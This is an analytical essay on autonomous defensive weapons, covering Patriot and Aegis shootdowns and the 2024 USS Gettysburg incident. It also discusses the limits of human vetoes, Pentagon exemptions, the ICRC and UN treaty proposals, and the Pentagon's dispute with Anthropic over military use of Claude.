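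### Patriot crews, Aegis crews and two theories of accidents

Scharre explains the Patriot shootdowns using Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are "normal" in some technologies. These technologies are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the failures that began the accident took thirteen seconds. Each Patriot shootdown required an unlikely chain of events, but with so many batteries and aircraft, some such chain was likely. The standby order fits the theory particularly well because it was a safeguard that created a new way to fail.

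A rival theory holds that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents by training people hard, learning from near misses and expecting things to go wrong. Chapter 10 gives the example of the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The Navy then introduced a strict inspection programme called SUBSAFE, and had not lost a certified submarine by the time the book was written.

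Scharre places Aegis crews in this second group and the Patriot crews of 2003 outside it. An Aegis captain approves rules written for the ship and region, while Patriot crews chose from a few modes with rules the designers had set years before. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, whereas Captain Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews also learn from using the system daily at sea, while Patriot crews practised on undemanding scenarios. The Army judged Patriot commanders partly by how many trained crews they had ready, which gave the commanders a reason not to make training harder.

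The machinery differs less than this contrast suggests. In the Auto-Special drill at Dahlgren, Aegis was set to fire as soon as an officer turned the key. A Patriot launcher on standby in automatic mode was in much the same state, and ordering it to ready had the same effect as turning the key. The Aegis crew knew their action would make the system fire and intended it to, while the Patriot officer either did not know or had forgotten.

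Scharre doubts that the Navy's habits would fully survive a war, in which crews would face situations they have never practised and an enemy looking for weaknesses. But he also wrote in 2018 that nearly thirty years had passed without another accident like the one on the USS Vincennes. Because Aegis crews seldom let the computer fire by itself, that record is good evidence for restraint but poor evidence of how often the automatic setting would make a mistake if they used it more.

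### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served the military. In Scharre's account, an Iranian F-14 fighter left at nearly the same time, and the crew confused the two tracks. They became convinced that the airliner was the fighter, although it was following its normal route and sending an IFF signal. When it did not answer their radio warnings, the captain ordered the crew to fire. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The captain had some reason to fear waiting, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

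The Vincennes crew had correct information but misread it during a gun battle. Scharre argues that more automation might have saved the airliner, because Aegis with well-written rules should not have fired at it. That is plausible, but it depends on the IFF signal, and a rule that spares aircraft with a working signal would not have protected the Tornado.

The long gap after the Vincennes ended on 22 December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Its carrier group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier, Janes reports, and had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. The Houthis were attacking with drones and cruise missiles, and according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Gettysburg had misidentified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile.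 Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second jet, which escaped, and targeted a third without firing.

The Navy's investigation found that the captain himself made the decision to engage, that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that action at several levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's summary, carried by SeaWaves, blames too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when a commander seems to be wrong. Militarnyi reports that the investigators also found problems with the ship's equipment, so the captain's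 judgment may not fully explain the engagement.

The accidents involving the cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg weaken one part of Scharre's contrast. He counts it as a strength of Aegis that an experienced captain holds the authority to fire, but in both cases the captain made the mistake. The Vincennes crew shared it, and the Gettysburg crew failed to correct it.

### When a veto works

| Shootdown | Deaths | Who or what fired | What the operators believed | What pointed the other way |
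|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Captain gave the order | A fighter was attacking | Civilian route and IFF signal |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Patriot crew launched | An anti-radiation missile was coming | A changing flight path, had they waited |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Launcher fired automatically | A ballistic missile was coming | The jet's own track and IFF signal |
| F/A-18F, 2024 | 0 | Captain decided to engage | A cruise missile was coming | The Navy says several levels could have prevented it |

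Automatic fire accounts for one of the 293 deaths. Crews use it much less than human control, so this does not show that it is safer. But the cases do show that a person's approval is not enough to prevent this kind of accident.

The accidents also show that limiting these weapons to objects gives people little protection. Three of the four crews thought their target was a missile, with nobody inside. The limit governs what operators intend to hit, so it fails whenever they or the computer misidentify the target.

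Keeping people beside a weapon guards against it firing out of control, but none of these four weapons was out of control. The closest case to that in Scharre's book is a South African anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers on a firing range in 2007. He attributes it to a mechanical fault and does not class the gun as autonomous. An officer risked her life trying to stop the gun, but it still fired into the neighbouring gun position. Being close to the weapon can also make a crew quicker to shoot because they may think they are the target, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did when they believed a missile was coming for them.

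Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that supervisors can at least prevent a second wrong shot. This assumes that the supervisors find out the first shot was wrong. The Patriot crew saw the Tornado vanish from their screen and thought they had succeeded. Nobody understood what had happened until the aircraft failed to return. If another Tornado with a broken IFF had followed the first, the crew would have had no reason to hold fire.

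A crew has a real chance to veto an attack when the weapon stays off until it is needed and the crew knows exactly which action will let it fire. The crew also needs evidence that does not come from the weapon's own computer, and enough time to use that evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but no such evidence on its screen, so it was in effect approving the computer's label. The Aegis crew at Dahlgren met most of these conditions, but in a drill with one simulated target.

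An operator cannot do this checking when an attack leaves only a few seconds, so the useful decisions come earlier. After 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off. That check could have revealed the Tornado's fault while its crew still had time to follow the procedure for flying without IFF.

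## Where defensive autonomy ends

People who call a weapon defensive may mean that it targets only objects, that it stands beside what it protects, that it fires only when nobody has time to decide, or that nobody can use it to attack. A Phalanx gun firing at a missile two kilometres away nearly meets all four tests. Sentry guns, armed robots, interceptor drones and the missiles on Aegis ships each fit at least one of them poorly. The limits on target and time are the most dependable. American policy has loosened the limit on place, and purpose depends on how a crew uses a weapon, which outsiders can rarely check.

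### Target: objects, and the people inside them

The Pentagon's exemption can cover automatic fire at a piloted aircraft, because the aircraft counts as equipment. A stricter rule would allow automatic fire only at targets with nobody inside. It would limit a ship's defense less than one might expect, because radar can detect an aircraft minutes before it arrives. By the horizon formula used earlier for missiles, a radar 20 m above the sea can detect an aircraft flying at 100 m from about 60 km away. At 250 m/s, the aircraft would take four minutes to arrive. An aircraft at 9,000 m would come into view about 400 km away and take 27 minutes at the same speed. The crew may have to decide sooner, since the aircraft can launch a missile from a distance, but they could still fire automatically at the missile. The stricter rule would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because both the computer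 and the crew misidentified it as a missile.

Sentry guns raise the question of whether the exception covers weapons that target people on foot. The best-known is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the border with North Korea. Accounts of its autonomy conflict. In 2007 IEEE Spectrum reported that it had an automatic mode, although a company engineer told the magazine that a person should make the final decision to shoot. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the gun could not fire automatically at what it detected. If he was right, it was a semi-autonomous weapon, and the common description of it as a killer robot is wrong.

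The evidence is clearer for another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* describes it as able to operate without human supervision. Its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator had to unlock the gun before it could fire.

Wyatt also reports that the gun can tell uniforms apart and warns people before it fires. Those features help, but a uniform does not show whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes this objection in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which automatic fire at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking those laws. Urgency is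 also a weak reason to let a sentry gun fire on its own. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s takes over five minutes to cover 500 m, which is long enough for a guard to check a screen.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, instead draws the line based on the environment. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and approved fire at the wrong location in 2009, wounding two of his own men. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where soldiers have to judge what people intend. That is a good argument against the sentry gun. But he is too confident when he calls it straightforward for sensors to tell targets apart in the sky, since Patriot's mistakes happened there.

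### Place: robots and interceptor drones

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, objected to the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, he imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. The cannon would not need senior approval as long as it did not target people, so the robot could fight enemy tanks it wandered near, even though, he points out, tanks usually have people inside. He also argues that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

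His reading fits the text. The cannon meets the location requirement because it sits on the robot it protects, but the robot's owner can send it towards the enemy. An operator must still supervise the cannon, and the law of war still applies, but neither condition stops a commander from using a supply robot as bait. The Pentagon could close most of this gap by requiring that the weapon be intercepting an attack, as it already does for crewed vehicles. The cannon could then shoot down an incoming rocket but not open fire on a tank that had merely come into range.

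Breaking Defense concludes that a remote weapon may still fire if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The directive requires a backup way to stop the weapon, which should prevent this, but a backup that worked in testing may fail under jamming.

Interceptor drones stretch the idea of local defence much further. Ukraine began using them in large numbers in 2025 against the Shahed, a slow attack drone that Russia launches by the hundred. A pilot steers the Sting, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, using video from its camera. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the American-made Merops, which Ukraine also uses, can navigate with AI when jamming cuts its communications. In early 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited interceptors with most of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv.

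If a crew sends an interceptor after a particular Shahed, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last part of the flight. An interceptor that patrols and attacks any drone matching its criteria is a harder case. A gun that reaches 2 km covers about 13 square kilometres, while an interceptor that can search out to 20 km covers about 1,260. With the same density of traffic, the interceptor would encounter a hundred times as many friendly drones and light aircraft. Even a base commander standing beside the launcher could not see most of what it might hit, so the old requirement to keep the weapon on site would help little compared with a limit on the area it may search.

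### Time: firing at the launcher

The radars that predict where a mortar bomb will land can also trace its path back to the mortar. A computer could pass that position to a gun and fire back at once, but this would not stop the bomb already in the air. Delaying the return fire may let the mortar crew escape, whereas people under attack may die if an interceptor is fired too late.

Firing back could still protect people if the launcher has more to fire. A Grad, a Soviet-designed truck with 40 rockets, can launch all of them in about 20 seconds. A shell fired back from 10 km away, averaging 400 m/s, would take 25 seconds to arrive, too late to stop any of that salvo. Defenders have a better reason to fire back at a mortar that keeps firing for several minutes, but a person then has time to check whether civilians are near it.

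The Pentagon's exemption for staffed bases covers weapons that intercept attacks, so an automatic strike on a launcher should need senior review. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not mention interception. If rockets were landing around an uncrewed truck, the Army could argue that destroying the launcher defended the truck.

### Purpose: one missile for aircraft and ships

The US Navy bought the SM-6 missile, which Aegis controls, to shoot down aircraft and missiles, but in a 2016 test it used one to sink a retired frigate, the Reuben James. American warships had already fired older air defence missiles at an Iranian gunboat, the Joshan, in April 1988. Because the same missile can be used for defence or attack, an inspector who counted the missiles on an Aegis ship could not tell how many were defensive. A crew could write a rule telling the system to fire at fast objects heading for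 the ship, or one telling it to fire at any warship within range.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls Phalanx "purely defensive". Newer versions can also fire at small boats, but the gun reaches only a kilometre or two, so it can attack very little unless the ship sails close to the target. Range is therefore a better guide to a weapon's purpose than its label, and inspectors can measure range, whereas a captain can change the firing rules by pressing a button.

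### Three rival rules

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, describes Phalanx, C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome as a step toward full autonomy. It acknowledges that these weapons seem less dangerous to civilians because they stay in place and shoot at munitions, but expresses doubt that supervisors with only seconds to act can do much more than accept the computer's plan. The report calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and closer study of the defensive ones.

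The two groups have since focused on other weapons. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, most supporters of a treaty want to ban two kinds of system, those that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. Phalanx could stay in service under such a treaty if its crew's supervision counts as meaningful control.

In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, and limit how long, over what area and how often they may fire. It would also require human supervisors who can intervene, and it suggested keeping the weapons away from civilians. That last suggestion would be a mistake for missile defence, because a city under attack is full of the civilians the interceptors protect.

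The ICRC counts missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as military by nature, but a civilian bus carrying troops may have returned to ordinary use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore has a sound reason to consider the kind of object being targeted, though its ban on targeting people would not protect a tank's crew. On Kallenborn's point about tanks, the ICRC and the Pentagon are closer than their public disagreement suggests.

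The United States holds that no class of autonomous weapon needs a ban. Horowitz writes that weapons protecting bases and ships skip senior review because the existing checks are sufficient. A weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review anyway. He accepts that showing a weapon can recognise ships or aircraft is easier than showing it can judge whether a person is a lawful target. He sees this as a reason for caution about particular missions, while the ICRC sees it as a reason for a ban.

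| Automatic use | Pentagon's 2023 exemption | ICRC's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer fires at a piloted warplane in a massed attack | Exempt | Allowed within limits |
| Sentry gun selects people | Senior review | Banned |
| Supply robot fires at a nearby tank | Exempt, if this counts as defence | Permitted target, with limits on area and time |
| Interceptor searches 20 km around a staffed base during a drone attack | Exempt, if this counts as local | Allowed within limits |
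| Base defences strike a rocket launcher | Senior review | Allowed against the launcher, banned against its crew |
| Aegis ship fires at a warship that has not attacked | Senior review | Permitted target, with limits on area and time |

A definition can also create an exception without mentioning defence. Wyatt describes a 2018 Chinese proposal that counts a weapon as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it is active. This definition excludes Phalanx, but it would also exclude an offensive weapon that its operators could switch off.

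### Has the exception already spread?

The 2023 revision is a fair test of the claim that defensive weapons are a step towards something worse. It loosened the exception's limits on place, by covering networked defence, and on time, by relaxing the terms for uncrewed vehicles. It kept the limit on targets, so weapons that select people still need senior review.

This does not show that accepting Phalanx caused the growth. Horowitz points to the war in Ukraine, where jamming disrupts remotely piloted drones. Armies would want autonomy for that reason even if Phalanx had never existed. But Horowitz does use Phalanx as a precedent to show that automatic fire can be compatible with human judgment. He then applies the same reasoning to a missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be overruled, and to an uncrewed aircraft that attacks bombers, which he admits is a harder case. Neither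 weapon defends a ship against an attack already under way, so someone can consistently accept Phalanx and reject both.

The military reply is that drone swarms leave no alternative. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked on a podcast who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers.

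He is right about small drones that appear close by. If 50 of them come into view 2 km away at 30 m/s, they arrive in 67 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each could approve fire at six, so the base would need nine operators working at once. A Shahed flying at 50 m/s, by contrast, takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, long enough for one operator to approve 60 targets. Piloting 60 interceptors is much harder, but software can do the flying after a person has chosen the target. A swarm of slow drones therefore justifies automatic steering more than automatic target selection.

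The Pentagon is trying to get such defences into service sooner. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the original version of Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 28 September, which already told officials to treat delays as risks. The memo also orders a single process to approve tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months, and a 30-day review of how the department requests radio frequencies. A joint task force will keep shared hazard assessments for safety reviews. These measures are meant to speed up the approval of equipment and do not address who selects its targets.

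### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

Michael had argued about exceptions for months with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract language had allowed missile defence.

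Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile scenario and for drone swarms, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years and "exceptions doesn't work". Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence at some point in the talks, but they still dispute what Amodei said in December.

Michael has a point about companies granting exceptions one scenario at a time. A general rule allowing automatic fire only at incoming weapons, and only when a person has no time to choose, would cover both of his examples without a new negotiation. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Golden Dome, the planned missile shield with weapons in space, which Michael also raised. He called automatic fire there low-risk because the weapon would only target something coming at it. The targets are missiles and the time is short, but it is hard to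 call a shield for a whole country local defence.

Anthropic's main argument was that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Allowing autonomous missile defence is consistent with that argument only if mistakes there are rarer or less harmful, which is plausible in space but less so in crowded airspace.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, and the company said it would sue. OpenAI reached its own agreement. Under the reported wording, quoted by Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause may restrict very little because, as Horowitz stresses, the directive requires human judgment rather than a human in the loop.

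### The UN talks

Diplomats in Geneva have faced the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In a speech published on the Dutch government's Netherlands and You site, the chair of their expert group listed as a controversial point whether to include existing defensive systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, created no separate class for these systems. It defined an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention, and it left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". It also called for limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, much as the ICRC had proposed.

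Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a system's purpose. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said the group had considered such proposals and not adopted them. He said the definition should rest on what a system can do, not its design purpose or primary function. Ireland had opposed what was apparently the phrase "designed to", which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes as "design 2", arguing that it would create a loophole.

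The definition excludes a system when the people carrying out an attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway gave a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road as an example of such a group. On that reading, Aegis falls under the definition in Auto-Special, but not when its crew fires at a missile they have picked out.

A weapon can meet the definition and still be legal. Türkiye stated for the record that the text permits automatic functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. The ICRC complained in August that the draft neither banned targeting people nor restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. So although that draft did not exempt Phalanx, it also did not ban automatic sentry guns as such.

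The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the treaty's member states agreed on 21 November to open a path towards international rules, although the United States and Russia were reluctant. Most states had entered the meeting wanting a legally binding agreement. Any agreement could still include an exception for defensive weapons.
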